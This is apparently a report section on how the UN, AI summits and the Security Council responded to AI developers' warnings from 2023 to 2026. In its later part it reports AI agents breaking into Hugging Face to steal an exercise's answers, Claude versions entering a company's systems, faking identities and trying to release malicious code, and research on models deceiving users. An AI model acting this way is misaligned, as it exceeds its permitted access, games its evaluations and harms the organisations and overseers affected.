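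The resolution came almost ten months after the extinction statement, and the timing is the only link between them. Its title is about using AI for sustainable development, a cause poor countries could support whether or not they believed the developers. Like the resolution, the American speech to the Security Council in July 2023 emphasized trustworthy AI and development goals, and it did not mention the developers' warnings. Public worry about AI may have made diplomats more willing to agree, but journalists, governments and the companies' customers had also contributed to that worry.

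World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, according to a timeline by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The Compact covers much more than AI, including internet access, data and human rights online, but in it member states agreed to set up the scientific panel and the dialogue. It is the only agreement that Guterres himself had tied to developers' alarm. On 12 June 2023, he listed it as part of the answer to their warnings. This shows how he promoted the Compact but not why governments signed it, and he had been asking them for one since 2021.

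The panel and the dialogue reached the Compact through the advisory body's interim report, published in December 2023, and its members' briefings to governments throughout. The final report appeared only three days before leaders adopted the Compact, too late for negotiators to work from it. The members wanted a scientific panel because AI companies knew far more about the technology than the rest of the world did. Clark had complained to the Security Council about the same advantage in July 2023.

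## Company warnings at the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Governments also discussed the developers' warnings outside the UN, at a series of AI summits that Britain began in November 2023 and South Korea, France and India continued. Company leaders and ministers both attended, so governments could respond to the warnings in person. The participants signed several texts, none legally binding.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

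A week before he hosted the first summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made nearly the same argument as Guterres. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed in May. He told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk, and acknowledged that some experts thought people would never lose control of AI. But he said the consequences of losing control would be very serious, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of such risks.

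For this version of the argument, Sunak needed the developers' testimony only to show that a catastrophe was possible enough to be worth some money and attention, not that it was likely.

He had less trust in the developers' judgment of their own products. He said they were the only people testing AI for safety, but they did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of, and they were competing to build the best models fastest. He therefore argued that governments should not let them mark "their own homework".

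Sunak proposed testing and ruled out a "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something that people did not yet fully understand. Russia had told the Security Council in July that ignorance about AI was a reason for years of expert discussion. Sunak, by contrast, funded work to reduce that ignorance. Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models. He also had commercial reasons to avoid strict regulation. He wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and the government's access to their models depended on their goodwill.

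At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They attributed part of the danger to abilities that people did not fully understand and so could not easily predict. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

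The United States, China, Britain and France all signed the declaration, so four of the Security Council's five permanent members had accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe. Less than four months earlier, no member had mentioned the developers' signed statements at a Council meeting. The declaration does not mention them either. Sunak's speech shows that the developers' warnings influenced the host, but other governments may have had other reasons for signing, including the analysis of AI risks that Britain had published the week before with help from its intelligence agencies.

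The signatories accepted the danger but committed to very little. They agreed to study the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again in 2024. They did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or mention extinction.

Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, met in a smaller group on 2 November to discuss testing. China was not among them. In his closing remarks, Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The UK government also reported an agreement on "state-led testing" in its summary of the summit.

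The agreed text is softer. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants recognised the importance of working together on tests, and governments would "plan" to invest in their own testers and share results. No company committed to handing over a particular model for testing, or to withholding one that failed.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, was one of three civil society representatives taking part. She praised the commitments on testing but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported. Vance later used a similar worry to argue against regulation.

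The participants left more ambitious policies for the next summits, but they agreed to an international report on the science of AI safety, led by Bengio and modelled on the climate panel's work. The report let governments check the developers' claims against the judgement of people outside the companies.

### Seoul, May 2024

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

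Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, copy in AGORA) required the framework to include thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would find intolerable unless reduced. The company would check how close its models were to each threshold and explain what safeguards it would use. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

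A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide someone with an ordinary biology degree through making a deadly virus. If tests suggested that its next model could do this, the company would have to add filters against such requests and protect the model from theft. If people could still get round the filters, it would have to withhold the model, however much it had spent on training.

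Anthropic had made a promise of this kind in September 2023, and most of its main competitors made similar ones at the Seoul summit. These promises were a much costlier signal than the statement on extinction, because a company might lose a great deal of money by keeping one. However, the companies set their own thresholds and decided for themselves whether a model had crossed them. They could also change their approach, as long as they published their reasons. Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

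At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had discussed testing at Bletchley, adopted a general declaration on cooperation. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it. The next day, the UK government announced that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Common thresholds would have stopped each company from choosing one that suited it. But states had still not agreed on common baselines for frontier systems when Guterres asked for them at the Security Council on 24 November 2026.

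### How well the companies kept the Seoul commitments

Most of the best-known signatories published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published policies and reported that four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories after the summit. Ten of the 12 companies named in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* were among those 16. Some of the other original signatories still had not published a framework long after the February 2025 deadline. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), reviewers found that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had no published framework, and they urged Mistral to publish a full one.

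The same reviewers concluded, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger line. Some had made the pledge depend on what their competitors did. The reviewers also found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could decide to stop.

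Anthropic's case is the best documented. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with a new version, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open to scrutiny. Firstpost reported that the company no longer considered itself bound to pause, and that it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

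Anthropic's explanation supports Guterres's argument but hurts the company's reputation. Anthropic had promised to stop on its own and now said that competition made the promise too hard to keep, as one would expect if developers cannot manage the danger alone. But the Seoul promise had no exception for competition, and companies already knew in 2024 that they had rivals. A government therefore has reason to discount the next voluntary promise that a rival's behaviour could undo.

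It is less clear whether any of the four companies broke the Seoul commitments. The text let them change their approach if they explained why, and weakening a promise to stop is different from passing a threshold and continuing. The reviewers graded companies' general safety practices and did not check them line by line against the Seoul text.

The grades were also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the seven reviewers shared its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalised companies that let customers download models and add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to be careful with the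 grades. These reasons matter less for the finding about pauses, because Anthropic itself announced its change of policy.

The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so they could not count OpenAI's slowdown on Astra, announced in August, or the training delay Anthropic announced on 30 November. Both companies showed restraint, but neither restored a general promise to stop at a stated threshold.

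By October, six companies had signed another set of voluntary promises, this time at the White House. *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026), a South Korean news report, describes them as extending safety checks to outside auditors and company boards. Outside audits would address one weakness of the Seoul summit promises, which left companies to judge themselves.

### Paris, February 2025

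France dropped Britain's word "safety" and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Euronews (2025) reported that the hosts made clear they were "open for business". At about the same time, the EU announced a €200 billion investment programme, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges*. Experts did discuss loss of control at side events, but according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, the leaders preferred to talk about innovation and faster progress.

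More than 60 nations, including China, signed a statement on responsible AI, but the United States and Britain did not, PBS reported. A British government spokesman said the text did not sufficiently address national security and the challenge that AI posed to it, according to Newsday (2025). He denied that Britain was following Washington. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. The American government, by contrast, was mainly worried about too much regulation. Refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence of whether a government took the developers' warnings seriously.

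Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement that Anthropic published, he predicted that AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He warned that people might use such systems to make weapons of mass destruction, and that the systems might act dangerously on their own. He cited his company's research, in which models that were not trained very carefully could deceive their users. He also cited the report that Bengio's group of nearly 100 experts had published before the summit.

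His main request on safety built on the promise companies had made in Seoul to publish safety plans. He wanted governments to "enforce the transparency of these plans" and help outside evaluators measure the risks, but he did not ask governments to enforce the thresholds in the plans. A year later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A transparency law would have made this easier to see but would not have prevented it.

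### Vance's reply to the warnings

J. D. Vance, the American vice president, gave the most direct answer to developers' alarm at any of the four summits. He told the leaders in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity and was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025).

Vance argued that people who ask for safety regulation very often already have an advantage in the market. In the recording on Dailymotion, he says that when "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. An incumbent is a company that already leads its market and can afford to comply with a rule more easily than a new competitor can.

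Vance also argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, in remarks quoted in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025). On this view, a government that acts on the warnings gives up benefits for its citizens and protects the companies that gave the warnings.

Guterres and Sunak treated AI developers' warnings as unusually credible on the assumption that developers were speaking against their own interest. Vance directly challenged that assumption and found the warnings suspicious because they came from developers. Even if he was right about their motives, governments still needed another source to judge the size of the danger. Every leader at the summit had access to Bengio's report, which did not come from an incumbent AI company.

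Vance's question is worth asking about each proposal. Amodei's request for enforced transparency would have mainly burdened companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, and added very little expense for a start-up that only uses them. His request in the same statement for more attention to the supply of chips does less well by this test, as does Anthropic's later call for chip controls. The question applies equally to companies that ask for no rules at all.

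Part of the passage also seems to be about censorship rather than the danger Amodei described. Vance went straight on to say that governments could trust people to "consume information" and debate ideas, and he complained about foreign censorship. Suspicion of powerful companies is a strong argument against letting them help decide what people may read. It has much less to do with whether an AI agent might break into a hospital's computers, which open debate would not prevent.

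### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country, and much of it concerned access to AI. Altman said there that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate on AI, an idea OpenAI's founders had published in 2023. He also said that safeguards were urgent and warned against concentrating the technology in one company or country. Amodei's stated concerns included AI systems acting on their own, misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses.

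The American delegation rejected global governance of AI, which left little prospect of an international agency, and Guterres did not propose one. In his speech, he asked for a $3 billion fund for developing countries and said he wanted to "replace hype and fear with shared evidence" (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, 2026). He did not cite the developers' warnings that he would use in September.

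More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. It dealt largely with sharing AI's benefits through wider access to computing power, skills and scientific tools, and it supported secure and trustworthy AI in general terms. Its measures were voluntary. The United States could sign because the declaration did not create the agency Altman had described or impose any duty on American companies.

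### What changed between the summits

| Text | Who agreed to it | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To study frontier risks and cooperate on them |
| Bletchley statement on testing, 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | To work together on testing new models |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish thresholds, and to stop if they could not keep risks below them |
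| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 nations | To develop shared thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | More than 60 nations, without the US and Britain | To promote responsible AI |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries | To cooperate voluntarily, mainly on access and benefits |

The developers' warnings became more specific over these years. In 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. By the Paris summit, Amodei was giving dates and citing experiments on deceptive models. Governments meanwhile paid less attention to the danger, even as more of them signed the summit declarations.

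Changes of government and the hosts' priorities explain much of the shift in the summits' agendas. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit. AI was not a deciding issue in either election. France wanted investment and India wanted wider access, and each host had a large say in the agenda. The shift therefore does not show that governments had examined the warnings and found them weak, or that there was new evidence that AI was safe.

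The companies weakened their promises to stop even as their warnings grew sharper. A sceptic could conclude that they never meant the warnings, but the change is also consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it could not hold back alone in a race without rules. The summits gave governments no way to tell which explanation was right, because they let the companies set the thresholds and decide whether to stop.

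The Bletchley summit's plans for testing and an independent scientific report were more useful for assessing company warnings than any of the later declarations. A government with its own evaluators can find out whether a model deceives its users or helps people build weapons, so it has much less need to settle Vance's question about why an incumbent is asking for rules.

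## The Security Council and the red lines appeal, 2024 and 2025

The Security Council discussed AI again on 19 December 2024 and 24 September 2025. None of the experts who briefed it at those meetings ran a company that builds frontier AI. In 2024 Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta, told members that existing systems posed no threat to human survival. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, told them that people might permanently lose control of AI. Two days before Bengio spoke, more than 200 public figures, including senior staff at AI companies, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. The Council took no decision at either meeting, and governments had not agreed on the limits by early December 2026.

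### A calmer expert, December 2024

The United States chaired the Council in December 2024, a month before Trump took office, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken presided. The briefers were LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who sat on Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board.

LeCun said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024). He repeated the reasons he had given the *Wall Street Journal* that year, including that existing systems could not really plan. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence, probably within a decade or two, but said they would "do our bidding and remain under our control", and that guardrails would shape their behaviour much as laws shape people's.

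LeCun agreed that developers should test models rigorously. On regulation, he mainly asked governments to harmonise their rules so that the rules did not hinder open-source models. Meta had a large stake in this, since people had downloaded its free Llama models 650 million times. Sacks later accused Anthropic of spreading alarm that suited its business, and one could likewise say that LeCun's reassurance suited Meta's. But he had expressed these views publicly for years, so he very probably believed them.

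LeCun's forecast is harder to assess than his description of 2024 systems because it depends on guardrails that nobody had yet built. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exceeded the limits their developers had intended, which is evidence against relying on current methods. But LeCun expected superintelligent systems to be designed very differently, so the incident does not settle whether people could control them.

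Li said little about danger. She wanted governments to see AI as "a strategic asset to invest in" as well as a technology to regulate, because a few large companies and countries had most of the computing power and data. She proposed an international network of public research centres, which would also set norms for responsible development. She said researchers still had much to learn about the scale of risks such as bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems.

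Guterres did not repeat the developers' warnings he had cited to the Council in July 2023. He talked mainly about war, citing reports that algorithms had already helped make life-and-death decisions and warning of the danger of connecting AI to nuclear weapons. He asked states to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue quickly, and to agree by 2026 on new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. LeCun's argument hardly affected his case, because a badly designed targeting system can kill people without being superintelligent.

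No state used LeCun's view to argue against stricter rules. Several thanked him, then described dangers he had played down. South Korea's representative warned of AI "being out of human control", and Slovenia's agreed with Guterres that AI was both a great opportunity and an existential threat. Algeria wanted a binding framework to prevent the illegal use of military AI. Blinken said the Council should help "set, update, and eventually enforce international norms on AI".

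Russia's representative accused Washington of writing rules for others and exempting itself, as he said it had done on trade and climate. He also listed Meta among the rich companies whose spending he said was leaving developing countries behind. Russia opposed new rules for AI weapons as premature, but its representative did not rely on that argument. China objected to a few countries imposing rules on everyone else.

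The speeches are weak evidence of how persuasive LeCun was, because diplomats usually write their statements before they hear the briefers. The same caution applies to the Council's muted response to the alarming testimony of July 2023.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, at the start of the week when world leaders address the General Assembly, a group of non-profit organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Red lines are limits on AI that nobody may ever cross. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on them by the end of 2026 and to ensure they were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

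The Global Call for AI Red Lines made much the same argument Guterres would make a year later. It said that many experts, "including those at the forefront of development", expected meaningful human control of AI to become increasingly difficult, and that governments therefore had to act while they still could.

Some of those developers signed the appeal themselves, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton, and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are not among the names on the campaign's website. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, which no large American developer did. Signing required little of Z.ai, which as of July 2026 still had not published the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit.

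More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the call at its launch, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Those totals later rose to more than 300 and 90. Most signatories came from outside AI development, including former presidents, economists, human rights advocates and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry's claims, wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the text's prediction of superhuman AI, but he signed because he thought people had done too little about the risks. A government could likewise support limits without accepting the most alarming timetable.

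Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The organisers planned to present it again at UN headquarters three days later. The call was an appeal from private citizens, not a draft resolution, so no government had to vote on it or reply.

### What the limits would forbid

The organisers left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but they gave examples. Some would ban uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would ban behaviours of AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion article on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that a government can enforce a ban on a use by punishing whoever breaks it. For a ban on a behaviour,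 developers would have to show before release that their system would never behave that way, even if a user tried to trick it.

Each limit also needs a definition precise enough to test. An inspector could check fairly easily whether a system had copied itself to another computer, but would find it much harder to decide whether the system had sought too much power, because an agent that asks for more computing time may only need it to finish its task. The article suggests identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using examples to narrow the grey area between them.

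The article concludes that even with a good definition, developers of current language models "probably" could not prove that their systems would stay within the limits. It argues that regulators should demand proof anyway, as they do from the operators of nuclear plants. Demanding proof is reasonable when the danger might be irreversible, but it makes an agreement much less likely. The campaign calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. That is plausible for nuclear launch decisions, since the American and Chinese presidents had already agreed that people should control them. But a strict rule on model behaviour could take nearly every leading model off the market, and the companies and their governments would resist it.

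### What became of the deadline

As steps towards an agreement, the organisers hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and that the Global Dialogue would define more in Geneva in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would start them. This plan would only have started treaty talks by the deadline, although the call had asked for limits to be in operation by then.

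The New Delhi declaration contained only voluntary measures, mostly about access to AI. IISD reported that in Geneva, Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. Delegations from 163 countries attended, but the meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs instead of an agreed list of prohibitions. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes, which include unequal access, human rights and the protection of children.

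The idea gained some support in September. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body on the day of Guterres's last address. The organisers' plan included a coalition of this kind, but these leaders issued their own call, not a treaty.

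At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline was almost eleven months after the campaign's, which was then five weeks away.

The campaign did keep the subject in front of diplomats. It reported six workshops and contact with officials from more than twenty countries in its first six months. Participants in every workshop raised the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The organisers saw this as a sign of possible agreement, but people who come to a workshop on red lines are more likely than most officials to want them. The campaign also counts Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international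 guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

Fifteen months was probably too short to agree on red lines in any case. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the campaign cited as a precedent, and the UN took about three years to set up two AI bodies with no power to make rules. The deadline reflected how fast the signatories expected AI to improve.

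### Bengio and Choi at the Council, September 2025

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the Council's debate on 24 September 2025. It was the Council's third formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many countries outside the Council also took part.

Bengio told the Security Council that AI might surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to build systems that would reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. LeCun had told the Council nine months earlier that guardrails would be enough. Bengio thought AI could end up operating "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to the United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He asked governments to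 plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small".

Bengio told the Council about the red lines call, which he had signed, and asked for research into ways for countries to verify each other's compliance with an agreement. He also warned governments against giving up their sovereignty to AI companies. He had much of a developer's expertise without a frontier company's commercial interests, so the charge of regulatory capture hardly applied to him. LawZero, the non-profit he had recently founded to research safer AI, might benefit from the larger research budgets he requested, but this is a much smaller interest than Anthropic's or Meta's. However, he could not inspect unreleased models as the companies' own staff could.

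Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, was more concerned about who could build AI. Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* quotes her as saying that when only a few have the resources, "we leave the rest of the world waiting at the door". She wanted governments to pay for smaller models that need less data and computing power, and for systems that work well in more languages.

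Guterres again left out the developers' warnings. He asked for human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, protection against false information and help for countries with little AI. He also repeated his request for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

### The American, Chinese and Russian replies

Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House's science and technology office, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He called "so-called existential risk" one of several ideological fixations that endangered progress. He argued that broad overregulation stifled innovation and encouraged centralisation, making the tyrannical use of AI more likely.

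The American position had reversed since Blinken spoke in December, when the United States favoured enforceable norms after hearing a scientist who saw no existential risk. It now rejected global control, even though the scientist it had just heard did see such a risk. The change of president explains the reversal far better than anything the experts said. Vance had told the Paris summit to be suspicious of big companies that ask for safety rules, but Kratsios dismissed the danger even though Bengio did not speak for a big company. Suspicion of the companies' motives was therefore not Washington's only reason for rejecting the warnings.

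Kratsios's worry about tyranny deserves an answer, since a world authority over AI could abuse its power. But the worry is a weaker objection to red lines that each country enforces at home, which the campaign's organisers also proposed. Trump echoed Kratsios's "totally reject" when he spoke to the General Assembly a year later, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

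China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted AI to remain under human control and the UN to play a central role in governing it. He did not cite developers or scientists. He criticised technological barriers between countries and promised 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries.

Russia's representative described the danger more gravely than either of them. He said nobody fully understood the risks, and that a race to develop AI without enough attention to safety could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". He still thought the Council was the wrong place to discuss the risks, because Western states had too many seats there. He preferred the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and other bodies open to all states. A government can therefore accept the gravest warning and still reject a particular institution,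 and Guterres's argument based on developers' warnings does not help states choose one.

### Unequal access as a reason for rules

None of the governments that spoke on 24 September cited a warning from an AI company. Lee came closest when he quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, as comparing AI to a cute tiger cub that might grow up to be dangerous. Lee added that if AI did destroy humanity, "as many experts warn", the cause would probably be a failure to agree on common norms. Most developing countries gave other reasons for acting.

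| Country | Main reason for concern | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data | Equal access to AI and clear rules for military use |
| Sierra Leone | A few countries and companies hold great power over AI, and earlier inventions had brought Africa slavery and war | A global governance framework |
| Somalia | Dependence on foreign technology could become "digital colonialism" | Global standards and fairer access |
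| Panama | Private developers escape public scrutiny | International regulation and independent audits |
| Pakistan | In its recent conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against the other | UN-based governance and a ban on uses without meaningful human control |
| Morocco | Terrorists could acquire AI | Council measures like those that keep weapons of mass destruction from such groups |

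Sierra Leone and Panama reached a conclusion close to Guterres's without relying on developers' warnings. Doubts about the companies' honesty weaken their argument less, since anyone can see that a handful of firms build the most powerful models. But their argument supports somewhat different policies. A country that worries about being left behind wants computing power and training, and it may suspect that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, also refused to let Africa become a "lab rat" for new technology, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. Safety testing before release would help with both his concern and Bengio's.

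### What a debate without a decision can do

Blinken adjourned the 2024 meeting without a resolution or any other decision. Lee suspended the 2025 debate until the next afternoon because many speakers were still waiting, and the Council had made no decision by then either. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI five days after the 2024 meeting, but one of its committees had already recommended the text, so the resolution cannot be attributed to the Council's discussion.

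Such debates can still be useful because governments state their positions in public, where others can hold them to those positions or notice when they change. After Kratsios spoke, countries that wanted international oversight knew that they would probably have to begin without the United States. Rivals can also publicly confirm a promise they have made to each other. In December 2024, Blinken and China's representative both told the Council that their presidents had agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

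A debate also lets smaller countries propose ideas that the Council could take up later. Morocco modelled its proposal on resolution 1540, a binding 2004 decision requiring every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Slovenia asked for regular briefings from the Secretary-General on AI and security. The Council can sometimes agree on modest steps of this kind, as in October 2024, when it issued a statement under Switzerland's presidency promising to take more systematic account of scientific advances that could affect peace. Such statements do not bind states, but they need the consent of all 15 members, including the United States, China and Russia.

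## AI executives at the Security Council, 23 September 2026

The day after Guterres's address, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the dangers of AI, together with Yoshua Bengio. France called the meeting after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Britain and France accepted the warnings and wanted international rules. The United States and Russia opposed such rules, and China spoke mainly about access to the technology. News reports of the meeting record no decision.

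### Why France called the meeting

France held the Council's monthly presidency in September 2026, when many foreign ministers were in New York for the general debate. On 14 September a French diplomatic source said a Council meeting on AI should take place the following week, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). Two days earlier, Amodei had published his essay on slowing down.

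Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and explained his reasons five weeks later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He wrote that particularly serious accidents had happened over the summer, although OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make their models more secure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise they were supposed to solve. Versions of Anthropic's model Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and created false identities to try to release malicious code. None of these models should have had access to the internet. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

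On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The public therefore learned of the incident about three months after it happened.

Barrot says the incidents led France to act, and he does not credit the executives' warnings. The timing suggests the warnings may have helped, because when the French source spoke, the break-in at Hugging Face was two months old and Amodei's essay was two days old. But France would probably have announced a meeting around then anyway, because its presidency fell in September and the next one was more than a year away.

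France's tone on AI had changed. France had dropped the word "safety" from the name of its February 2025 AI summit. The United Nations reported that at the Council's debate in September 2025, the French delegate called AI "the major technological revolution of our century" and pointed to a partnership on AI that France had launched with Canada.

France also had to explain why AI was the Council's business, which Brazil and Russia had questioned in 2023. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, summarises France's argument that AI gives more people access to expertise in computer security, biology and chemistry that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. For example, someone who knows how a virus infects cells can use that knowledge to design a vaccine or a weapon.

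This argument covers deliberate misuse better than it covers the incidents that prompted the meeting, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But the Council has acted on dangers that nobody intended. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security.

### How France chose the speakers

Barrot wrote that he had decided to summon ("convoquer") Altman, Amodei and Delangue. The Council can invite anyone it considers competent to inform it but cannot force private citizens to testify, so the three executives came voluntarily. Barrot's account suggests that he chose them because of the incidents. Two ran companies whose agents had caused incidents, and the third ran a Franco-American company that had suffered one. Bengio was co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel.

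A French official announced the order of speakers the day before, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Bengio would speak first and Altman second, followed by Amodei and Delangue by video.

No Chinese company took part, and the news reports mention no invitation to one. This may be because Barrot chose speakers to fit the incidents he described, which involved American companies' agents. But it meant that China's government had to rely on its main rivals' executives to judge the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had distanced his company from the calls to slow down, did not brief the Council either, so members heard more agreement about pacing than the industry had reached.

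The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The formal meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 had also covered weapons, disinformation and unequal access. Members had discussed AI informally on 2 September 2026, but according to the center's *Aware but Unwired*, that discussion was about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts.

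Anthropic sent a co-founder, Jack Clark, in 2023, and Meta sent its chief scientist in 2024. In 2026 the Council heard from the chief executives, who could decide whether to train the next model. Guterres had briefed members at all three earlier formal meetings but was not one of the four briefers in 2026. Governments could now question the developers' own statement of their warnings instead of his summary.

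### Bengio on the companies' choices

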